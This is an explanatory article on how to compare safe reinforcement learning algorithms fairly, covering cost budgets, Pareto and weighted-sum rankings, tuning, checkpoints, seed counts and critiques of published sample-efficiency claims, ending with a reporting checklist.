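| Method | Wins | Safe tasks | Wins, limit 26.25 | Safe tasks, limit 26.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 8 | 79% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 5 | 92% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 5 | 83% |
| PPOLag | 2 | 96% | 1 | 100% |
| PPO | 2 | 12% | 2 | 12% |
| PPOPID | 1 | 79% | 1 | 96% |
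| PPOCost | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |

P3O has the most wins and PPOLag is safe most often, so the ranking depends on which count is used. Tomilin and colleagues call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest methods and note that PPOLag fails to reach high returns. On the middle level of a navigation task, for example, PPOLag had a return of 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, while FOCOPS had a return of 73.3 at a cost of 24.6. Both were safe, but PPOLag left most of the cost budget unused.

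A count of wins does not measure their size. On the hardest version of a task where a six-legged robot has to walk without putting certain feet down, P3O won with a return of 0.1 because every other safe method had 0.0. PPO, which does not account for cost, earned 15.6 there. No method solved the task safely, but P3O's win counts as much as any other. PPO's two wins come from tasks where its policy happened to stay within the budget.

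The number of wins also depends on which methods are compared. Without P3O, three of its eight wins would go to PPOLag, which would then have five wins instead of two with the same policies. The share of safe tasks avoids this weakness because it compares each method only with the budget, but a motionless robot could score 100%.

### Small differences near the budget

When the limit rises by 5%, CRPO's wins increase from three to five and its share of safe tasks increases from 58% to 83%. Many of its policies have a cost just above 25.

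Final costs often cluster near the budget because the best feasible policy often uses all of it, and many algorithms push the cost towards it. Four of the CRAX environments use a simple rolling robot or a two-jointed arm. Running five constrained methods (PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO) on three levels of each gives 60 final costs, 33 of which lie between 24 and 26. If an algorithm meets the budget exactly, its measured cost is about equally likely to fall above or below it.

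Tomilin and colleagues require a cost below 25, whereas the usual definition of a feasible policy also allows exactly 25. Learner A, whose cost equals its budget in every episode, would therefore be unsafe by their rule. On the easiest navigation task, FOCOPS had the highest return of all methods, 37.2, at a cost of 25.1, but PPOLag won with a return of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. Although FOCOPS's cost per episode was only 0.2 higher than PPOLag's, it was put in the same class as PPO, which had a lower return than FOCOPS and a cost of 100.4. On the hardest task with the arm, CRPO had a return of 140.0 at a reported cost of 25.0, but FOCOPS won with a return of 125.4.

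Adding a tolerance only moves the cut-off. If the limit rises from 25 to 26.25, P3O and CRPO still fail a block-pushing task, both at a cost of 26.3. But removing the cut-off would let a high return compensate for any amount of harm, which the budget exists to prevent. When the budget is a legal limit or the point at which a machine breaks, a cut-off is the correct rule, and engineers can leave a margin by training for a smaller budget, such as 24. When 25 is just a round number, it makes more sense to report every method's return and cost and treat costs of 24.9 and 25.1 as equal. Whether such differences would persist with more seeds is a separate question.

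### Pareto sets and weighted sums

A Pareto comparison needs no cut-off and keeps every algorithm that no other dominates. On the easiest navigation task in CRAX, a comparison of final return and final cost keeps FOCOPS, PPOLag, CRPO and PPOCost. It removes PPO because FOCOPS has a higher return and a quarter of the cost. But it keeps CRPO, which has a lower return than PPOLag and a cost only 0.1 lower, so small differences can still affect which algorithms are kept.

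*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) ranks algorithms this way on industrial planning problems, such as scheduling a chemical plant or deciding which power stations to run. It counts an algorithm as Pareto-efficient if no other has both a higher return and a lower violation, which it measures by the average cost of the trained policy. This rule differs from Safety Gym's when there are ties. Learners A, B and C have equal returns, so all three are efficient under this rule, whatever their costs.

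Across eight problems and eight algorithms, the Pareto set contained one algorithm on two problems and five on two others. TRPOLag (TRPO-Lagrangian) was in the Pareto set on seven problems, more than any other algorithm. But it met the cost budget of 25 on only five problems, so it was over budget on at least two of the problems where it was in the Pareto set. CPO met the budget on four problems, the second most, but was in the Pareto set on only one.

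Calling an algorithm efficient only means that no other algorithm in the comparison was better on both measures. Ramanujam and colleagues could also compare the algorithms with the true best return for these problems, because an optimisation solver can calculate it. They called a problem reasonably solved if some algorithm came within 35% of that return at a cost below 25. Five of the eight problems met this standard. TRPOLag was the only efficient algorithm on a chemical scheduling problem that no algorithm reasonably solved.

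To choose within the Pareto set, Ramanujam and colleagues use a weighted sum,

$$S_\alpha=\alpha\tilde R-(1-\alpha)\tilde C,$$

where $\tilde R$ and $\tilde C$ are return and violation on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculate it for 101 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and select the algorithm that comes first for the most values. TRPOLag was best in this sense on three problems, and FOCOPS and SACLag on two each.

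The rule avoids choosing a single weight, but it treats every weight as equally plausible. If a violation at a plant means an explosion, the half of the range that weights return above safety is irrelevant to the plant's operator. The sum also applies a fixed penalty to cost, which the constraint was meant to replace.

Rescaling can also hide a difference in cost between two algorithms when a third has a much higher cost. Suppose algorithm X has a return of 80 and a cost of 20, Y has 90 and 30, and Z has 100 and 1,000. Each measure is rescaled so that the lowest value in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Y then has a rescaled return of 0.5 and a rescaled cost of only 0.01. X comes first for about 2% of the weights, Y for 64% and Z for 34%. Without Z, Y's rescaled cost becomes 1, and X and Y each come first for half of the weights. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that their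 normalisation can shrink large differences in violations and so favour methods with high returns.

Some efficient algorithms cannot rank first at any weight. Suppose three algorithms have rescaled returns of 0, 0.4 and 1 and costs of 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle one is efficient, since the only algorithm with a higher return also has a higher cost. Its weighted sum, $0.9\alpha-0.5$, exceeds the first algorithm's sum of 0 only if $\alpha$ is above 0.56, and the third algorithm's sum of $2\alpha-1$ only if $\alpha$ is below 0.45. A user with a cost limit between 0.5 and 1 would still choose the middle algorithm.

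### Return plotted against cumulative cost

All these rules compare finished runs. Learning curves show what happened during training. They usually plot return against environment steps, but plotting return against cumulative cost shows how much harm an algorithm causes before it reaches a given return.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) plots return against safety violations as its main comparison. Simulated robots have to run without falling over or, in one task, without touching the ground with their head. Each violation ends the episode, so the horizontal axis counts failed episodes. The paper's algorithm, SMBPO, learns a model of the environment, predicts ten steps ahead and penalises predicted violations, so the agent can learn from some violations without committing them. The paper compares it with MBPO, the same algorithm with the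 penalty set to zero. MBPO also learns from few samples but incurs more violations, so it looks better when return is plotted against steps than against violations.

When return is plotted against cumulative cost, the slope at any point is the return gained per step divided by the cost per step. An algorithm that gains 10 units of return in a million steps at a cost of 0.05 per step gains 2 units of return per 10,000 units of cost. An algorithm that learns half as fast at a cost of 0.01 per step gains 5, so its curve is 2.5 times as steep against cost, although it is half as steep against steps.

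A plot of return against cumulative cost doesn't show how many steps an agent took to learn. If the agent improves without incurring any cost, its curve rises vertically, whether the improvement takes ten thousand steps or ten million. A plot of return against steps likewise leaves out cost, but readers can see both steps and cost when the two plots are printed side by side with the same vertical scale.

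*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) plots the highest return so far, instead of the current return, against total cost. Readers can compare algorithms along a vertical line, which shows the best return each reached for a given total cost, or along a horizontal line, which shows the cost each incurred to reach a given return. The paper's own algorithm, Marvel, did best on both comparisons. The highest return so far can be misleading, however, because it may belong to a policy that exceeded the budget. An agent that earned 100 in one over-budget episode and later settled at 50 within its budget would still score 100. Counting only policies that stay within the budget would correct this. If an algorithm begins with a trained policy, its total cost should include any cost incurred in training that policy.

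Averaging over seeds also needs care on this chart, because seeds normally run for the same number of steps but end with different total costs. If five seeds end with total costs between 10,000 and 50,000, the average includes fewer seeds as cost rises past 10,000, and only the runs with the highest total cost remain at the right-hand end.

The ranking can also change depending on which kind of cost is plotted. A horizontal line at the return target gives these values for the invented learners.

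| Learner | Episodes | Total cost | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 20,000 | 0 |
| B | 600 | 15,000 | 7,500 |
| C | 300 | 20,500 | 15,000 |

Each learner is best in one column, so which is best overall depends on the user's limits on samples and cost. Someone who can run 500 episodes and accept a total cost of 25,000 has to choose C. With 700 episodes and a total cost of 16,000, only B reaches the target. If no training episode may exceed its budget, only A is acceptable. These limits are cut-offs too, and a small change in one can change the answer, but readers can use the two curves to apply their own limits.

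## Fair comparison with the state of the art

Readers can apply their own limits to two learning curves only if the runs had comparable conditions. When a paper claims to beat the state of the art, readers also need to know whether its baselines, the existing algorithms it compares against, include the strongest ones.

### No single leader

Safety-Gymnasium, the 2023 successor to Safety Gym, is the most widely used set of tasks for comparing safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated robots. On-policy methods such as PPO learn only from fresh data, off-policy methods such as SAC also reuse older data, and model-based methods such as ActSafe learn to predict the environment.

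Recent comparisons cover only parts of this field. Tomilin and colleagues tested mainly on-policy methods on their own benchmark, CRAX, where P3O and FOCOPS performed best on the most tasks. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) compares five methods on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a simulated robot earns reward for moving forward but must stay below a speed limit. The table gives the final results, averaged over five seeds, with a cost budget of 25.

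| Method | Steps | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah cost | Swimmer return | Swimmer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSM | 1 million | 2,754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |
| ALGD | 1 million | 2,695 | 42.0 | 49 | 6.5 |
| CAL | 1 million | 2,631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |
| RAC | 1 million | 5,014 | 391.7 | 75 | 14.5 |
| RESPO | 10 million | 2,323 | 8.4 | 37 | 8.4 |

Safe Score Matching (SSM) is the paper's own algorithm. It uses a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action in several steps. This policy can represent two very different good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. ALGD combines a diffusion policy with a Lagrangian method, and CAL is an off-policy Lagrangian method. RAC and RESPO are designed to avoid violations at every step. RESPO is the only on-policy method in the table.

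SSM has the highest return of the methods within budget on HalfCheetah, but on Swimmer both ALGD and RAC achieve higher returns within budget. Neither comparison includes a model-based method, so they do not show how ActSafe or the newer SBSRL would rank.

Whether on-policy or off-policy methods lead also depends on the number of steps. After one million steps on HalfCheetah, RESPO had a return of 447, far below the others. With the 500 million steps per run that Tomilin and colleagues used, neither family led consistently. For example, on a task where a humanoid moves under a low ceiling, SACLag had a return of 4,988 and PPOLag had 2,719.

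A claim about sample complexity needs a strong baseline from each family of algorithms that could plausibly do the task with the available steps. It also needs a carefully tuned ordinary Lagrangian method, because a complicated new algorithm should at least beat the simple one. An algorithm that ignores cost is a useful reference because it shows whether the cost budget restricts anything.

### One task name, several tasks

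Rerunning the methods takes more work than tabulating the best published score for each, but it is fairer because tasks with the same name often differ. The CRAX versions of Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks have more goals and denser hazards, and Tomilin and colleagues warn against comparing scores between the two versions.

Even closely matched tasks can give different sample counts. PPOLag was trained on a four-legged robot in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium with the same speed limit, cost budget and episode length. In both benchmarks, the final return was near 3,000 and the final cost near 25, but the return levelled off after about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. The two simulators compute contact with the ground differently, and the two programs use different network sizes and handle extreme actions differently. A nearly twofold difference between sample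 counts from these two benchmarks therefore may not reflect a difference between algorithms.

A budget of 25 can also be stricter on one task than on another. CRAX episodes last 200 steps for the reaching arm and 2,000 for the block-pushing robot. If each unsafe step costs 1, the same budget allows violations in 12.5% of the arm's steps but only 1.25% of the block-pushing robot's. In *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024) set a budget of 0.5 on Safety-Gymnasium's task for the four-legged robot, a fiftieth of the 25 that Tomilin and colleagues used there. Rerunning every baseline on the same version of the task avoids the errors these differences cause.

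### The same cost signal, budget and steps

Two algorithms can run on the same task and still receive different information about danger. CAL trains on a cost that counts the steps above the speed limit. SSM learns from a number that is positive during a violation and negative otherwise, so the number can also show how close a safe state is to the limit. If this extra information helps SSM, a comparison that ignores it makes the algorithm itself look better than it is.

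The methods also have different safety targets. CAL and ALGD are designed to keep expected cost at or below 25, whereas SSM is designed to avoid every violation. This stricter target partly explains SSM's near-zero cost. Testing whether SSM handles safety better requires giving a Lagrangian method a similarly strict budget.

Li and colleagues made such a comparison on a task where a car drives to goals among hazards in a fixed layout. With a budget of zero, a Lagrangian method with a diffusion policy had a return of 36.3 and a cost of 1.3, while SSM had a return of 36.1 and a cost of 1.0. SACLag, which uses a simpler type of policy, had a return of 29.0 and a cost of 5.7. Most of SSM's advantage over SACLag on this task seems to come from the diffusion policy, which the first Lagrangian method also uses.

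Training every method for the same number of steps prevents any of them from benefiting from extra training, but a short run can make a method designed for long runs look worse than it is. RESPO's return on HalfCheetah rose fivefold between one million and ten million steps. Li and colleagues report its results at both points, so readers can judge it after either a short or a long run.

### Equal tuning effort

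An algorithm's settings can affect its return more than the method it uses to limit cost, as the PPO clip did on CRAX's block-pushing task. Tomilin and colleagues started from settings that other researchers had chosen for walking robots without safety constraints. They then varied one setting at a time on three tasks, using three seeds and runs of 300 million steps. The table gives the returns on the block-pushing task. The entropy coefficient sets how strongly the algorithm rewards random actions.

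| Method | Starting settings | Clip lowered from 0.3 to 0.1 | Entropy coefficient raised from 0.005 to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 25.3 | 81.2 | 70.1 |
| PPOPID | 31.4 | 81.4 | 69.7 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 74.5 |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 | does not use a clip | 29.3 |

The three methods that overtake FOCOPS with the lower clip keep their costs within 1 of the budget. On the arm task, P3O also overtakes FOCOPS, which starts at 112.9, by rising from 28.9 to 116.4 with the lower clip. Changing one of FOCOPS's own settings also improved it, raising its return from 52.8 to 71.2 in runs of 500 million steps.

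The main CRAX ranking uses the default settings. It fairly compares how well the methods work with those settings, but it is a poor guide to how well each can work at its best.

Equal tuning means giving every method the same number of trial configurations, the same steps and seeds per trial, and the same rule for choosing the best one. Identical settings do not achieve this, because a value that suits one method can harm another. The higher entropy coefficient more than doubled the returns of three methods but cut FOCOPS's return by 40%. A method with many sensitive settings will do worse under equal tuning, which is reasonable because its users would face the same search.

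Reported results should come from different seeds than those used to select the configuration, because selection favours lucky runs. When Li and colleagues retuned RAC for runs of one million steps, they fixed the selection rule beforehand and used separate seeds for reporting. However, they disclose that earlier results on the reporting seeds partly influenced which configurations they tried.

### Whether tuning belongs in the totals

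Tuning an algorithm can take more samples than the final experiment. The CRAX search tested 11 configurations of PPOLag on the block task, each with three seeds of 300 million steps. This took 9.9 billion steps, compared with 5 billion for the ten runs behind PPOLag's reported score. If the tuning runs had averaged the cost budget of 25 per 2,000-step episode, they would have incurred about 124 million units of cost.

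Counting tuning runs can also reverse a ranking. Learner C reaches the return target in 300 episodes and learner A in 800. Suppose A works with its default settings, but C needs three tuning runs to the target before its final run. C then takes 1,200 episodes and incurs a total cost of 82,000, compared with 800 episodes and a cost of 20,000 for A.

However, there are good reasons to report tuning separately. Engineers may tune an algorithm once and use it on a hundred machines, so counting the whole search toward one machine would overstate the sample and cost complexity of training it. The total also depends on how thoroughly researchers tune, so including it in the headline figure would favor those who barely tuned their own method. Finally, tuning trials run in a simulator harm nobody.

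The most useful way to divide trials is by where they take place. Trials on the machine that will do the real task should count toward the totals, because they wear out the machine and endanger people nearby, as the final run does. Trials elsewhere should be reported separately. Researchers can also choose the settings on one group of tasks and keep them fixed on another, which measures how well an algorithm performs for someone who cannot tune it.

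### Charging for prior knowledge

An agent that starts with a safe baseline policy has an advantage over one that starts without one. For example, the algorithm of Yun and colleagues requires the machine's exact equations of motion and a small region where a simple controller provably keeps the machine safe. It first trains a backup policy that brings the machine back to this region. It then learns the task while a filter changes any action that would prevent the backup from working. Yun and colleagues report 100% safety in tests on a simulated vehicle and a quadrotor. CPO and SACLag do not require the equations or the backup, so their lower safety shows how much this knowledge helps, but is little evidence of which algorithm learns better from experience.

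One remedy is to give the baselines the same knowledge. For example, a Lagrangian method could also start from Wendl and colleagues' cautious driving policy. If that is impossible, researchers can add the samples and safety violations needed to acquire the knowledge to the totals. Running the first phase of Yun and colleagues' algorithm inside the known equations takes only computation. But if engineers had to crash a real vehicle to measure how it moves, both the samples and the crashes count.

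A small share of the samples can account for a large share of the cost. In ActSafe's Safety Gym experiments, the 200,000 warm-up steps were 4% of the five million total. If each warm-up episode had a cost of 60 and each later episode a cost of 2, the 200 warm-up episodes would add up to 12,000 and the remaining 4,800 to 9,600. Leaving out the warm-up would then omit more than half of the total cost.

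Offline data, collected before training, need a similar judgement. Logs from human drivers who would have made the same journeys anyway add no harm. For logs from an earlier learning agent, the harm from that agent's mistakes counts, although it may be divided among several later projects that use the logs. Simulated steps need a separate column, because adding them to real steps would treat a simulated collision like a real one.

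### Fixing the checkpoint beforehand

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. Reporting only the best checkpoint favours methods with noisy results and frequent evaluations. Suppose a policy's true return stays at 100 throughout training and each evaluation has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest score among five checkpoints will average about 112, and among twenty about 119.

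Selecting the best checkpoint can also make an infeasible policy look feasible. If the true cost is 27, the budget is 25 and the measurement error is 3, a single evaluation has about a 25% chance of measuring a cost within budget. With twenty independent evaluations, the chance that at least one does rises to 99.7%. It is still reasonable to deploy the best checkpoint, but its reported return and cost must come from fresh test episodes.

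Using the last checkpoint removes the selection, but the result can then depend heavily on when training stops. In Li and colleagues' results on the speed-limit tasks, CAL and ALGD were both within budget on both tasks after 750,000 steps. At the fixed endpoint of one million steps, CAL was over budget on both tasks, and ALGD was over budget on HalfCheetah, where ALGD's mean cost had risen from 19.3 to 42.0. An average over the last tenth of training, chosen before the first run, would depend less on a single moment.

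### How many seeds

Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods on eight tasks with 20 seeds each to measure how quickly uncertainty falls as seeds are added. Half the width of the 95% confidence interval for the mean return and mean cost averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. They found little gain beyond five seeds on most tasks, but used ten for their main results.

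If results are roughly normal, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval for the mean is $t\,s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds, $n$ is the number of seeds, and $t$ is a multiplier that is larger for small samples. For the same $s$, the half-width is $2.5s$ with three seeds, $1.2s$ with five and $0.7s$ with ten. Going from five seeds to ten therefore removes about 40% of the uncertainty, which matters when two methods are close. If each method has a half-width of 22% around a similar mean, the half-width for their difference is about 31%, so a 20% lead is weak evidence that one method is better.

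Using few seeds can also give false confidence. On the arm and block tasks, the intervals were narrower with three seeds than with twenty because the first three runs happened to agree. If one run in five fails on average, three runs will all succeed about half the time, and the interval then won't reflect the risk of failure. Ten runs will all succeed only 11% of the time. Even with twenty seeds, the intervals on the hardest tasks had half-widths of about 30%.

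*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, by Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), recommends summarising such results with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. For returns of 0, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70 and 300, the ordinary mean is 85, which is not close to any of the runs. The interquartile mean is 63. To combine several tasks, researchers put the scores on a common scale and pool all the runs.

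Researchers can calculate an interval for the interquartile mean with the bootstrap. For eight runs, a computer draws eight results at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and calculates their interquartile mean. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of these means. With several tasks, it draws separately within each, so that every task keeps its number of runs. The method assumes no particular distribution, but the draws can contain only outcomes that occurred, so if all three seeds in an experiment succeeded, every draw consists of successes.

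The interquartile mean is a poor summary of cost because it may leave out the dangerous runs. If six of eight seeds cost 20 and two cost 980, the interquartile mean is 20, well within a budget of 25, while the ordinary mean is 260. RAC's seeds split in a similar way on HalfCheetah, where two of five broke the speed limit at almost every step and the other three hardly ever did. For cost, a paper should report the ordinary mean, the worst seed and the number of seeds over budget.

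An interval also shows when the data are insufficient to tell whether a method is feasible. On HalfCheetah, CAL had a mean cost of 28.3 with a standard deviation of 12.5 over five seeds, which gives an interval from about 13 to 44. The table above lists CAL as over budget, but the interval includes the budget, so CAL may or may not be feasible. SSM's cost on Swimmer was 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, which is clearly within budget.

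### ESPO's claim of 25–29% fewer samples

Gu and colleagues state that their algorithm, ESPO, needs 25–29% fewer samples than its baselines. Most on-policy methods collect a fixed number of samples before each update, but ESPO varies that number. When the policy's cost is near the budget, ESPO compares the change that would raise the return with the change that would lower the cost. It collects more samples than usual if the two changes conflict and fewer if they don't. It also collects fewer when the cost is far enough from the budget that ESPO can pursue only one of these aims.

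| Task | Baselines (million steps) | ESPO (million steps) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | 8 | 5.7 | 29% |
| Two-legged walker | 8 | 6.2 | 22.5% |
| Humanoid standing up | 8 | 5.1 | 36% |
| One-legged hopper | 10 | 7.3 | 27% |
| Four-legged robot | 10 | 7.6 | 24% |

The individual reductions range from 22.5% to 36%. The published range matches the averages for the two benchmarks, 29% for the first three tasks and 25.5% for the last two. On each task, all methods had the same cost limit.

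These figures count the steps in whole training runs, so they are not sample complexities, which count the steps needed to reach a common standard. Suppose ESPO collects 30% fewer samples than usual in 95% of its updates and 30% more in the other 5%. Over the same number of updates, it will use 27% fewer samples whether or not it learns well. The baselines ran for 8 or 10 million steps, but they may have reached their final returns much earlier.

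Gu and colleagues report higher returns for ESPO, which makes the claim more plausible, since an algorithm that merely stopped early would be unlikely to achieve them. A stronger test would be to set a return target and count the steps each method takes to reach it within budget. Another would be to give a baseline 27% fewer samples in every update. If that baseline did as well as ESPO, the saving would come from the smaller batches and not from ESPO's rule for varying their size.

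Gu and colleagues prove that ESPO converges at the same rate as CRPO, one of the baselines, and that varying the number of samples reduces the total, but they do not derive the percentage reduction either.

The paper plots the average episode cost during training against the cost limit, but does not report the total training cost in the main results. If the cost per step were equal, 27% fewer steps would also mean 27% less total cost, but ESPO's cost per step may differ. The baselines are all on-policy, so the comparison does not show how ESPO performs against off-policy or model-based methods.

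### Safe Score Matching's claim of four to six times fewer steps

Li and colleagues make their claim for one task, in which a simulated quadrotor has to fly to a target and stay there without hitting the ground or straying too far. SSM reached its reported performance within one million steps, while RAC took four million to converge and RESPO six million, hence the factors of four and six. CAL learned faster than SSM, converging within 500,000 steps, but its safety estimate accepted the most unsafe starting states, so there is still a good case for preferring SSM.

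Li and colleagues reran all the methods on the same task and evaluated each at its best checkpoint, but the step counts they report correspond to different levels of performance. SSM's count is the length of its training run, while the other counts are the steps each method took to level off at its own performance. SSM was closest to the target at the final step, but RESPO was slightly closer on average over the last 50 steps. Counting the steps each method took to come within a fixed distance of the target would give a clearer comparison.

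Tuning may have helped SSM as well. Li and colleagues tried nine combinations of two SSM settings on this task. The combination they used had an average final error of 0.32, while the other eight had errors from 0.45 to 2.35. They describe a comparable search for RAC only on the speed-limit tasks.

The quadrotor safety results cover the trained policies, and the paper does not report total violations during training. SSM would have the lower total cost if its average cost per step was less than four times RAC's, which is likely but unproven. On the speed-limit tasks, SSM's cost peaked within the first 100,000 steps and then stayed low. However, Li and colleagues trained SSM's policy with a different procedure on those tasks, so the results do not test the version used on the quadrotor.

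Such ratios depend heavily on the choice of baseline, and a ratio to the slowest baseline mostly reflects how slow that baseline is. On HalfCheetah, SSM had a return of 2,675 after 250,000 steps, more than RESPO's 2,323 after ten million, which would support a claim of 40 times fewer steps. The results would support the same claim for CAL and ALGD, which had returns of 2,451 and 2,533 after 250,000 steps and were both within budget at that point.

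### A reporting checklist

A paper that claims to need fewer samples or incur less cost should report:

- the version of the task and simulator, the episode length, the cost function and the cost budget;
- what information about danger each method receives, and the level of safety it aims for;
- results after equal numbers of steps, including a strong baseline from each relevant family;
- the number of configurations tried for each method, the rule for choosing among them, and the samples and cost spent on the search;
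- everything an agent had before its first step, with the samples and cost of obtaining it;
- the return target and the checkpoint rule, both fixed before training;
- the steps each method took to reach the target within budget, with the share of seeds that succeeded;
- the total cost, the excess cost and the largest excess in one episode, from all training episodes;
- the result of every seed, with confidence intervals and the number of seeds over budget.
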